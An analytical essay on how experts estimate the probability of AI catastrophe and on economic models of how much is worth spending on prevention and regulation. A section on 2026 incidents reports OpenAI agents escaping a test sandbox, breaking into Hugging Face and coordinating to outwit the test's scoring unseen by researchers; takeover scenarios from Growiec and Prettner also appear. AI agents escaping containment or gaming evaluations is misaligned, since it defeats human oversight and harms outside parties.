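AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For the latest survey, in December 2024, it wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at five leading conferences or in one leading journal. About 10 per cent replied. The results came out in September 2026. On average, respondents gave an 18.3 per cent chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*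 (2026). The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier.

That doubling makes the change in opinion look larger than it was. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 2023 mean was already 16.2 per cent. Many respondents answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 per cent when slightly more than half of all respondents answer 10 or higher. In 2023, between 38 and 51 per cent gave such an answer, depending on the wording, according to Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart in the peer-reviewed version of that survey. In 2024, the share was 51 per cent across all the wordings.

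*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), describes the institute's standing panel, which includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. FRI also surveys superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions. In May and June 2026 it asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of the world's people within five years. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median answers for two scenarios. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, they put the chance at 0.08 per cent by 2030, 1 per cent by 2050 and 2 per cent by 2100. If AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks, they put it at 1, 5 and 10 per cent for the same years.

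*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher numbers. It is a Delphi study of 272 specialists in AI risk, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, participants rated whichever of 24 kinds of risk they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy.

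The experts first estimated the risks under "business as usual", in which companies and governments add no new AI safeguards. Their average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. They then assumed "pragmatic mitigations", meaning sensible and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Only five risks stayed above 10 per cent, though all 24 stayed above 5 per cent. The average estimate fell from 21.5 to 12 per cent for dangerous AI capabilities, from 21 to 12 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks, and from 16.6 to 7 per cent for competition between developers.

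These are cuts of 44, 43 and 58 per cent, close to the 40 per cent used in the invented example above for e, the share of the risk that strict rules remove. But they are weak evidence about any actual law. Saeri and colleagues did not specify the mitigations, so each expert could imagine a different package. The scenario also assumes that the efforts are cost-effective, which left experts little room to answer that the rules would backfire. Nor did Saeri and colleagues ask which measures would work or what they would cost.

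| Reported by | Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio, on AI Impacts | AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | None | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Expert panel, May–June 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | Median 2% (slow progress) or 10% (rapid progress) |
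| Saeri and colleagues | AI risk specialists, September–November 2025 | More than 1 million deaths, $100 billion lost or comparable harm, from one kind of risk | 2030 | Highest mean 21.5% (business as usual) or 12% (mitigations) |

### Why the estimates diverge

Much of the gap comes from different definitions of catastrophe. FRI's threshold is about 800 million deaths, 800 times the Delphi threshold of one million. The Delphi category is also very broad, because a $100 billion loss qualifies too. At $10 million per statistical life, a million deaths are a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times as much. Multiplying the 21.5 per cent by the cost of human extinction would combine the probability of one event with the loss from another.

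FRI also asked about a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave it a 62 per cent chance by 2050, the median superforecaster 70 per cent, and members of the public 35 per cent. So the experts expect a disaster that would pass the 50-death threshold in American state laws, but think one that kills about a tenth of humanity is unlikely.

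Different definitions can't fully explain the differences between the estimates. FRI's experts gave the smaller disaster at most a one-in-four chance by 2031. The Delphi experts gave nearly as high a chance by 2030 to catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone, although their threshold for deaths was 20,000 times as high. However, their category includes intangible harms that FRI left out, and the response format may have raised their figures. Someone who had no idea how bad the harm would be, and so spread the 100 points evenly over the five levels, would put 20 per cent on catastrophe.

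The estimates also depend on who responds. Saeri and colleagues recruited some of their experts through a public self-nomination form, and they warn that people who volunteer for such studies may be more worried than their colleagues. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave an average of 50.5 per cent before the event, on a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Low response rates could bias larger samples in the same way. If the 90 per cent of researchers who did not respond to AI Impacts' invitation would have given an average estimate of 5 per cent, the mean for everyone invited would be about 6 per cent instead of 18. They could also be more worried than those who replied. The survey probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts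 used to find respondents.

Some employees of those companies give high figures. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 per cent in an interview with the non-profit Palisade Research. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that they aren't representative, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Insiders know more about unreleased systems than most researchers do, but a few insiders' estimates don't show what insiders in general believe.

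The AI Impacts question has no deadline, so its answers don't fit directly into an analysis of a ten-year rule. FRI's figures run to 2050, which allows a rough conversion. If the risk were spread evenly over those years, the experts' medians would imply about 0.4 per cent per decade with slow AI progress and 2 per cent with rapid progress. These are far below the 10 or 18 per cent that people usually quote from the AI Impacts survey.

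Forecasters may also take future regulation into account. In the cost-benefit formula, p is the risk if light rules stay in place, but most surveys collect forecasts that don't specify what governments will do. FRI's experts gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. If forecasters thought a strict regime had a 50 per cent chance of arriving and would remove 40 per cent of the risk, their overall estimate would be 0.8p, and the analyst would have to raise it by a quarter to recover p. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk at 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. That estimate already has the right condition, but it is one person's opinion and unusually high.

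Analysts must also choose between the mean and the median. If every respondent deserves equal trust, the mean is the natural choice for calculating an expected loss, because the loss rises in proportion to p. But a few people who answer 90 per cent can raise the mean a lot. The median is much less sensitive to such answers, but it does not reflect how high they are. FRI's headline figures are medians and the Delphi study's are means, which widens the gap between them.

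### No base rate and no score

People can disagree even when they are forecasting the same outcome by the same deadline. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 forecasters and specialists with opposing views of the risk. The concerned group, all specialists in relevant fields, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent. The sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent.

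For most risks, a base rate would narrow such a gap. An insurer can check an estimate of a driver's crash risk against how often similar drivers crash. AI has no comparable record, so forecasters have to choose an analogy. Those who compare AI with earlier technologies, none of which wiped out humanity, will start from a low number, while those who compare it with the arrival of a more capable species will start from a high one.

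Later events won't soon show whether the estimates are right either. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to score the forecasts, and if it survives to 2100, that will be only weak evidence against an estimate of 10 per cent. Forecasters can show their skill on questions that resolve sooner, but small probabilities are hard to check even there. For example, a forecaster might give each of 100 independent events a 1 per cent chance. If the true chance is only 0.1 per cent each, there is about a 90 per cent chance that none will happen. But if the forecaster is right, there is still a 37 per cent chance that none will happen, so that result wouldn't show that the estimates were too high.

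Superforecasters earned their reputation on short time horizons, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* says of those in its 2022 tournament. Their record is a good reason to listen to them about next year's AI systems, but we don't know whether their skill extends to a unique event decades away. Knowledge of AI doesn't guarantee the ability to forecast such an event either.

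### Putting numbers on written scenarios

Surveys usually leave respondents to imagine how a catastrophe would happen. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes building estimates from detailed stories instead. The idea comes from American terrorism insurance, where the government sends insurers a description of a hypothetical attack, such as a radioactive car bomb on a particular street corner in Atlanta, and asks each insurer to estimate its own losses. For AI, the process would work as follows.

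1. **A team writes scenarios.** Each scenario explains what causes the disaster, how it unfolds and what might stop or limit it.
2. **Insurance underwriters price them.** Working independently of the writers, they estimate how likely each event is and how much damage it would do.
3. **Decision-makers combine the results.** In the simplest version of the model, the total loss over a period is X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N, where N is the random number of events and each Z is the cost of one event. The average yearly loss is the average number of events per year multiplied by their average cost.
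4. **The teams repeat the process.** Each round moves some events from the category of things nobody has imagined to the category of things people have imagined but not yet seen. A third category contains events that have already happened.

Including rare disasters that are missing from the historical record can greatly raise the estimated annual loss, as some invented figures show. Suppose that AI accidents have so far happened twice a year and cost $100 million each, for an average loss of $0.2 billion a year. Suppose also that underwriters expect a cyberattack costing $50 billion once in 100 years and a pandemic costing $2 trillion once in 1,000 years. These add $0.5 billion and $2 billion a year, which raises the estimate to $2.7 billion, more than thirteen times the figure based on history alone.

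The method's main weakness is that its result depends on an assumed frequency that no record can confirm. If the underwriters in this example expected the pandemic once in 10,000 years, the total would fall to $0.9 billion. Terrorism insurers at least know what buildings cost and how radioactive material spreads, but for an AI system that escapes human control, the size of the damage is as uncertain as its probability.

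Adding detail to a story makes it less likely to come true exactly as written, but can make it feel more plausible. Carpenter and colleagues therefore want underwriters to stay independent of the story writers, and they expect detail about causes and safeguards to restrain excessive fear as well as complacency. Analysts would still have to avoid counting overlapping stories twice. The Delphi study has the same problem because its 24 risks overlap. An AI-assisted bioweapon, for example, belongs in two of the categories. If the risks were independent and each had a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 71 per cent, but Saeri and colleagues warn against reading their figures as a high combined probability.

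The total omits events that nobody has imagined, however many rounds the teams complete. The method is therefore most useful for finding which steps in a scenario a rule could block. It can turn a vague belief that audits reduce risk into a claim about a particular safeguard, which engineers can test.

### The evidence from the incidents of 2026

All three main surveys predate the AI incident that attracted the most attention in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigated at OpenAI's invitation. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack, SMARTmania reports. The agents were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them so that they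 could outwit it. The researchers running the test didn't know about the breach while it was happening, according to a Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents.

The breach is strong evidence that safeguards at a leading developer can fail, since the isolation did not hold and human oversight did not make up for it. Hundreds of agents took part together, so an analyst shouldn't treat the agents' failures as independent. Nagaraj and Lee describe the same danger for banks. An analyst who had assumed that containment almost always works would now need a higher failure rate, and estimating it properly would also require knowing how many similar tests ended without an escape.

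An escape leads to catastrophe only if it escalates into enormous harm. The July breach killed nobody, but it is weak evidence of how often such failures would escalate. Even if ten of them had happened without a death, the chance of escalation per failure could be one in a million or as high as 26 per cent, the upper limit at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

How much the breach should raise someone's estimate of p depends on what they expected before it. If such a breach is twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't, an estimate of 2 per cent should rise to 3.9 per cent. If it is equally likely in both, the estimate should not change. Pessimists can argue that agents working together to defeat a test are an early form of the loss of control they fear. Optimists can reply that hacking is to be expected in a hacking test, and that a breach with limited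 damage gives developers and governments time to respond. Before the breach, some of FRI's forecasters gave a similar reason for their low estimates, saying they expected warning events to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. On their view, an incident that reveals weak safeguards can still make a catastrophe less likely, but only if governments or companies act on it.

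### Are the figures too weak to use?

Sceptics think such numbers don't belong in a cost-benefit analysis. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania notes that the quartiles of the latest AI Impacts survey are 1, 10 and 25 per cent, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. A newspaper poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts, reported in Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, found a similar split. Three mathematics professors at one Swedish university put the chance of extinction or a comparable loss of control by 2050 at 60 to 80 per cent, others considered the evidence very weak, and a third group said too little is known to give any estimate.

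Repetition can also make an estimate look better supported than it is. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question. Their median answer matched that of the researchers in the latest survey, but Kauk thinks the models were probably repeating published polls. People who have read those polls can do the same, so agreement among many respondents may provide much less evidence than the same number of independent answers would.

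Some critics cited in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also object on political grounds, arguing that speculation about extinction distracts from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. In a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, mentioned by Portfolio, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. That doesn't contradict the AI Impacts results, because someone can worry more about fraud and still think extinction has a 10 per cent chance.

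The main reply to the sceptics is that leaving catastrophe out of an analysis doesn't avoid the question. Dropping peL from the formula A + peL − C gives the same total as setting p to zero. None of the three main surveys supports zero, and even for the slow scenario, FRI's experts gave 1 per cent by 2050. An analyst can describe the risk in words next to the total, which is more honest than ignoring it, but the decision-maker still has to judge whether the risk outweighs the costs.

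This reply shows that zero should not be the default estimate, but not that 10 per cent is correct. The sceptics are right to reject any calculation that applies one survey's average to a different outcome and reports a precise net benefit.

Weak estimates also matter more for some decisions than for others. One of Hanania's readers argues that a 2 per cent chance of extinction calls for much the same policy as a 17 per cent chance. That is true if the analyst counts every life at the usual value, because both figures are then far above the break-even probability. But if the loss is $50 trillion in output, as in the first version of the invented example, 2 per cent is the break-even point and 17 per cent strongly favours strict rules. For a ten-year rule, an analyst could start from the range of 0.4 to 2 per cent that FRI's medians imply, then try the more extreme views of the sceptical and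 concerned groups. If the preferred policy changes within that range, the government needs better evidence or a decision rule that doesn't depend on a single probability.

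## How much is it worth paying to reduce the risk?

The median forecasts imply a roughly 0.4 to 2 per cent chance per decade that AI causes a catastrophe. Several economists and philosophers have estimated how much people should give up to lower a risk of about that size. They agree that society should spend more than it does, but some of their largest estimates depend on assumptions that are easy to miss.

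### The Covid comparison

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) begins *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* by comparing AI risk with Covid-19. The disease killed about 0.3 per cent of Americans, and the country lost nearly 4 per cent of GDP as people cut back their economic activity to avoid it. Many AI experts think the chance of a catastrophe over the next decade is at least 0.3 per cent, so Jones suggests that giving up a similar share of GDP could be worthwhile.

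He doesn't put much weight on the comparison, since the pandemic was short and nobody showed that 4 per cent was the right amount to give up. The 0.3 per cent is also the share of people who died despite the precautions, so it doesn't measure how many deaths giving up 4 per cent prevented. People who stayed at home in 2020 lowered their own risk, whereas individuals can't protect themselves from human extinction, so any sacrifice to prevent it has to be collective.

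Jones's second argument uses the value of a statistical life. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than annual GDP per person in the United States, which is about $85,000. Spread over twenty years, it comes to more than 5 per cent of GDP a year. Jones told Stanford GSB (2026) that even a 1 per cent chance of disaster would justify economically large steps.

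Removing the whole risk would be worth $100,000 per person, so a programme that removes a tenth of it would be worth $10,000 per person.

### Jones's model

To find the best level of spending, Jones models a person who divides income y between consumption c and prevention x. At the end of a period, usually ten years, humanity either dies out or survives. The person chooses x to maximise:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV, where c + x = y

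Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption during the period, δ(x) is the probability of extinction, V is the value of the rest of the person's life, and β discounts that value to the present. The person should keep spending on prevention until another dollar would bring as much satisfaction if they consumed it. Jones rearranges this condition to give the share of income, s, that should go to prevention:

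s / (1 − s) = responsiveness of the risk to spending × risk × value of life

The value of life is measured in years of consumption. Americans consume about $56,000 a year each, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. Jones thinks it plausible that 1 per cent more spending would cut the risk by at least 0.01 per cent of its level, which is a responsiveness of 0.01. With a risk of 1 per cent, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 per cent.

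The full model needs an assumption about how well spending works at every level:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)p + φp·e^(−αx)

Without any prevention, the risk is p. Spending can remove at most a share φ of it, and α determines how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. In Jones's baseline, p is 1 per cent, φ is one half, and spending a whole year's GDP on AI safety removes half of the removable part, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent. These pessimistic-sounding values are assumptions, as no data exist from which to estimate them.

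With these values, optimal spending in the model is 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen values, including a risk anywhere between 0 and 2 per cent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP a year. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the simulations and zero in 33 per cent, mostly where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. These figures leave out future generations, and giving weight to one future generation as large as the present one raises the baseline figure from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent.

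In a January 2025 draft, Jones wrote that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year "is optimal" in most scenarios. By March he had softened this to "can be justified", and he kept that wording in the abstract of the chapter he published later that year.

### Checking the recommendations against the $100,000

The percentages in the March version are hard to reconcile with the simple argument before them. The table takes Jones's results for six sets of assumptions and adds two columns. The first shows the total cost per person over ten years, taking income as $56,000 a year because the model treats income and consumption as equal. The second shows the value of the reduction in risk at $10 million per life.

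| Assumptions | Spending per year (% of GDP) | Risk afterwards | Cost per person | Value per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67% | $88,000 | $33,000 |
| Initial risk 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% | $46,000 | $11,000 |
| Initial risk 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% | $130,000 | $80,000 |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9 | 0.93% | $33,000 | $7,000 |
| 80% of the risk is removable | 20.8 | 0.39% | $116,000 | $61,000 |
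| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57% | $70,000 | $43,000 |

In every row, people pay more than the reduction is worth to them. The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The model measures the value of life in years of consumption, but the income people give up is measured over a decade. Ten years of payments therefore count as the loss of only one year's consumption.

If costs and benefits are measured in the same unit, the first dollar of prevention in the baseline case returns about 42 cents, so the best amount to spend is zero. Spending would be worthwhile only if the initial risk were above about 2.4 per cent, slightly more than the forecasting medians imply for a decade. By a rough recalculation, some spending would be worthwhile in about 15 per cent of the simulations, compared with 67 per cent in Jones's results.

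Prevention may still be worth the money after this correction, but the answer depends even more on how effective the spending is. If it were ten times as effective as in the baseline, the best level would be about 2 per cent of GDP a year. The 1.8 per cent from the short formula needs the same correction, which reduces it to about 0.18 per cent a year over a decade, still about $50 billion a year for the United States.

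Even without the model, the $100,000 figure implies that spending 1 per cent of GDP a year for ten years, or about $8,500 per person in total, is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 0.085 percentage points.

### When is faster growth worth a risk of extinction?

In his 2025 paper, Jones assumes that companies will develop AI. In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), he examined whether people should want them to. He supposed that AI would raise economic growth to 10 per cent a year but carry a one-time risk of killing everyone, and looked for the highest risk that people should accept.

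The answer depends heavily on η, which measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. A simplified calculation shows why. It assumes that people have forty years left to live and that a year of life at today's income is worth 4.5 years of consumption, which matches Jones's figure of 180 for the whole forty years. Their incomes grow by 2 per cent a year without AI and 10 per cent with it, and there is no discounting. The second column of the table gives the highest one-time risk of immediate extinction that these people should accept. The third column gives the limit if AI also lets them live ten years longer.

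| η | Faster growth only | Faster growth and ten more years of life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 44% |
| 2 | 8% | 27% |
| 3 | 4% | 23% |

When η is 2, unlimited wealth would raise the value of a year of life from 4.5 units to no more than 5.5. People who are already comfortable would gain little from becoming extremely rich compared with the great deal they would lose by dying. Jones wrote in the 2024 paper that "consumption gains have sharply diminishing returns and life becomes increasingly valuable."

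Extra years of life don't lose value in this way, because the fiftieth year is worth about as much as the fortieth. If AI leads to cures that people would otherwise not live to see, they are weighing the risk of dying from AI against the risk of dying from disease. Jones was surprised to find that relatively large risks of extinction could then be worth taking.

The argument is weaker for anyone who also cares about future generations. Future generations would lose everything if humanity died out, but they could still have the cures if the present generation developed AI more slowly. Most of the medical harm from waiting falls on people already alive, especially those who are old or ill.

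Even the people in the table who should accept a 27 per cent risk would gain from lowering it, and it can be worth giving something up to do so. A high tolerance for risk is therefore a strong argument against banning AI, but a much weaker one against a safety rule that delays the benefits only slightly.

### Growiec and Prettner's scenarios

Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach a far more cautious conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They consider transformative AI, meaning systems that could do every economically valuable task better than people, and divide the future into four steps.

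1. With probability p₁, transformative AI arrives.
2. If it does, there is a probability p₂ that it takes over the main decisions in society.
3. If it takes over, there is a probability p₃ that its goals conflict with human wellbeing from the start. Humanity then dies out or permanently loses control of its future.
4. If its goals are good at first, there is a probability p₄ that it can't correct them when circumstances change. This leads to the same disaster later.

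The total probability of disaster is:

p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If every step has a 50 per cent chance, the total is about 19 per cent. Very different beliefs can produce similar totals. For example, someone who is certain that transformative AI will arrive but thinks a takeover is unlikely could also get a total near 20 per cent.

The disaster can take several forms. An AI might not value people at all. Its goal might omit something people need, such as breathable air, or be so broad that it includes something lethal. Its activities might have side effects that build up slowly, or it might stop working after people came to depend on it for survival.

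If everything goes well, the economy grows by 20 to 30 per cent a year. Growiec and Prettner think growth that fast requires an AI takeover, because human decision-makers would otherwise slow it down. They compare this future with one in which people stay in charge and the economy grows by 1.75 per cent a year without any AI risk. The comparison leaves out the possibility that AI under human control could deliver much of the extra growth, although their list of scenarios includes a version of this. If that is possible, risking a takeover is less attractive, because people can have some of the extra growth without taking the risk.

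In their preferred case, η is 1.5, the discount rate is 3 per cent and successful AI brings growth of 30 per cent a year. A planner who cared about everyone's welfare would accept an immediate, one-off extinction risk of at most 0.28 per cent. The planner would accept certain eventual extinction only if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. If the danger kept rising with consumption, the planner would never go ahead with AI.

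Growiec and Prettner find that these results no longer hold when η is 1 or lower, because the value of wealth then has no upper limit and a rich enough future can outweigh a large chance of having no future. With η at 1, the acceptable risk rises from 0.28 per cent to 45 per cent. With η at 0.7, the planner would accept any risk short of certain death. They consider values above 1 more realistic because most studies of individual behaviour find them, but they warn that nobody knows how well those studies apply to decisions about extinction.

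### The value of life behind the 0.28 per cent

The 0.28 per cent also depends on how much a year of life is worth in the model. In Growiec and Prettner's utility function, it is worth nothing when consumption equals 1, which represents bare subsistence. Their published figures imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that much, which would put subsistence at about a dollar a year. With η at 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption. Jones's figures, which follow US government practice, imply about 4.5 years.

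The next table shows how the acceptable risk changes if a year of life is worth 4.5 years of consumption today and the rest of their preferred case stays the same.

| η | Growiec and Prettner's result | Recalculated with the usual value of life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Any risk short of certainty | Any risk short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% | 65% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 20% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 10% |

Someone could defend a very high value for survival, because extinction would end every family and culture at once, and people may reasonably fear it more than the same number of separate deaths. But that value would be a moral judgement, and the model's conclusion would follow largely from it. The values governments use for road safety and pollution don't support a figure nearly a hundred times higher.

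Growiec and Prettner also give little weight to the medical benefits. They accept that AI might reduce other dangers, but they compare its risk with the tiny chance that humanity dies out from something else, such as an asteroid. In Jones's calculation, the danger that matters is each person's own death from cancer or old age, which is nearly certain within a century. Growiec and Prettner's model has one representative person who lives until humanity dies out, so a cure for cancer counts only if it raises growth. Their approach suits a planner who cares about the survival of the species rather than, as in Jones's calculation, the people now living.

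Their estimates of willingness to pay are much more robust. Here they assume that nobody can stop AI development, and they set η at 1, which favours taking risks. They consider a 1 per cent chance of immediate extinction and a 1 per cent chance that AI later proves uncorrectable and causes extinction after fifty years. People would give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year, for ever, to remove both dangers. With the usual value of life, the minimum is still about 6 per cent.

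That figure is for eliminating the risk completely, which no one is offering to do. Growiec and Prettner compare it with an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risk in 2020, and call the underinvestment "colossal". Spending has presumably risen since then. The comparison shows that eliminating the risk would be very valuable, but not how much of the risk another billion dollars would remove.

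### Is it enough to count people alive today?

Some arguments for preventing extinction rely on the enormous number of people who might live in the future. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley think governments don't need these arguments. Many voters don't accept that it would be a terrible loss if future people never existed. A government that accepted this view would also have to impose extreme costs on the present generation for tiny reductions in risk, and would soon lose office.

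They consider a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, and count only the benefits to the United States.

1. The package costs less than $400 billion over ten years.
2. It lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points over the decade.
3. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people. With 330 million Americans, the package saves an average of 181,500 American lives.
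4. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. Discounted for ten years at 7 per cent, they are worth $646 billion, which is well above the cost.

About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would belong to Americans already alive. Their share alone is worth $517 billion, so the benefits exceed the package's cost even if people born later count for nothing. These assumptions are cautious, and Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more likely. With that reduction, the department's main value of life and a 3 per cent discount rate, the benefits would be more than twenty times the cost.

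The argument depends on the second step, which they support with a thought experiment. They imagine many worlds that fit what we know about our own, and judge that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them, which they call a low bar. From published estimates, they put the total risk from the three threats at about 1.85 per cent per decade. The package would need to remove about a twentieth of that risk to meet the bar, and more than a quarter to achieve their preferred estimate of a reduction of 0.5 percentage points.

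Shulman and Thornley's package has itemised costs of about $320 billion, of which at most $10 billion is for AI safety research and governance. Most of the rest goes on pandemics, where governments have more experience of what works. The package could therefore pass a cost-benefit test even if the AI part achieved nothing.

Judged separately, though, the AI part has a much easier test to pass. If lowering the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, each $1 billion spent has to lower it by about one in 650,000, and the full $10 billion by about one in 65,000.

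This is a good argument for paying for research, but it applies to strict regulation only indirectly. Shulman and Thornley warn that very cautious regulation of technology could deprive people of consumer goods and life-extending cures. They also say that only a government focused on the far future would pay researchers to slow dangerous technologies, even those with very small risks.

### Cheaper ways to save lives

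A policy can pass a cost-benefit test and still be a poor use of money, because something else might save more lives at the same price. Shulman and Thornley's package costs about $2.2 million for each American life it saves. This is well below the $7 million or more that American agencies use as the value of a life, and Shulman and Thornley argue that the package is more cost-effective than many transport and environmental rules.

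Spending to reduce AI risk compares less well with the cheapest health programmes. Worldwide, cutting the risk of five billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points would save five million lives on average, so at a cost of $400 billion, each life would cost $80,000. If a health programme in a poor country could save a life for $5,000, the same $400 billion would save sixteen times as many people, provided the programme could grow that large without becoming more expensive. To match that programme, the $10 billion spent on AI would have to lower the risk by 0.04 percentage points.

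Shulman and Thornley also test their package against a stricter standard. Analysts of American health care often recommend a treatment only if it costs less than a fixed amount per year of healthy life. At $100,000 per year, a 0.1-point reduction in risk is worth about $412 billion, barely more than the package costs. At the traditional threshold of $50,000, the reduction is worth half as much, which is less than the package costs, although they believe many of the individual measures would still meet the standard.

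The objection is strongest for a charity or an aid agency with a fixed budget, which should start with whatever saves the most lives per dollar. It is weaker for a legislature considering a safety law. Most of the law's cost would fall on AI developers and their customers, and rejecting the law wouldn't transfer that money to clinics abroad. The money would mostly go to private consumption instead, and the value of a statistical life measures how much consumption people will give up to reduce their risk of death. For a government that funds safety research from taxes, the strength of the objection is somewhere in between.

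Counting only deaths also ignores some of what human extinction would destroy. A health programme that saves five million people doesn't protect the billions who might live later. Someone who gives those future people even modest weight could prefer to fund AI safety even at a much higher cost per life saved.

### From willingness to pay to a particular rule

In October 2025, researchers at the American think tank RAND used the break-even method. According to a summary on RAND's *September 11 2001 Terrorist Attacks* page, they explored what must be true for the benefits of preventing, mitigating and responding to AI risks to justify the costs.

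The invented strict regime from earlier has a net cost of $0.4 trillion over ten years and removes 40 per cent of the risk. With Shulman and Thornley's cautious values for American lives, a catastrophe that kills five in nine people is a loss of about $650 trillion, and the regime breaks even if the risk is about 0.15 per cent. But the forecasters' medians are for a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. If it kills exactly a tenth of Americans, the loss is about $117 trillion and the break-even probability rises to about 0.85 per cent. That is within the forecast range of 0.4 to 2 per cent, so the regime is worth its cost only under the higher forecasts.

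If the same regime removed only 10 per cent of the risk, the break-even probability would rise to about 3.4 per cent, and the regime would not be worth its cost at any probability in the range. Economists know even less about how much risk a regime would remove than about how likely a catastrophe is, since surveys at least give a range of informed opinion on the likelihood. Jones, Growiec and Prettner, and Shulman and Thornley all had to assume what prevention would achieve or leave the question aside.

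The gap is wider for regulation than for research. Jones's model describes money that people spend directly on safety, but much of the cost of a rule, such as paperwork and delayed products, doesn't make anyone safer by itself. Two laws could each cost $100 billion, one by making developers test whether they can contain their models and the other by making them document procedures that no one checks. Being willing to pay $100 billion for safety supports the first law only if the tests work, and it doesn't support the second.

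Research on actual legal measures suggests that their quality varies. In the later RAND study *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) advise decision-makers to concentrate on the more promising kinds, including those that don't need the federal government. They think some current shortcomings could be fixed soon, for example with well-designed disclosure programmes and legal protection for researchers. Measures like these cost far less than a licensing system or a pause, so they need to remove far less of the risk to be worthwhile. At Shulman and Thornley's values, a disclosure programme that cost $1 billion over the decade would be worth its cost if it had one chance in 650,000 of preventing five billion deaths.

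## What does strict regulation cost?

The earlier examples used an assumed figure for C, the cost of the strict regime. That cost has four parts. Developers spend money on compliance, the public waits longer for useful products, some products and companies never appear, and the government pays for enforcement. Compliance is the easiest part to estimate and, for frontier developers, one of the smallest.

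### What developers pay to comply

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) put a price on strict rules for general-purpose models while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act. The non-profit group chose the most demanding text then under negotiation, a draft article from the European Parliament. It first added up what a developer invests in a model, including chips, other hardware, a year of staff pay and energy. It then estimated three additional costs:

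- Internal evaluations. Five extra staff, on San Francisco salaries, spend three months testing a model trained with 10^24 computing operations. The work takes a third longer for each tenfold increase in computing.
- External evaluations. These cost between about €100,000 and €410,000, judging by interviews with experts and prices in comparable industries.
- Documentation and quality management. These cost €360,000 for a model of any size.

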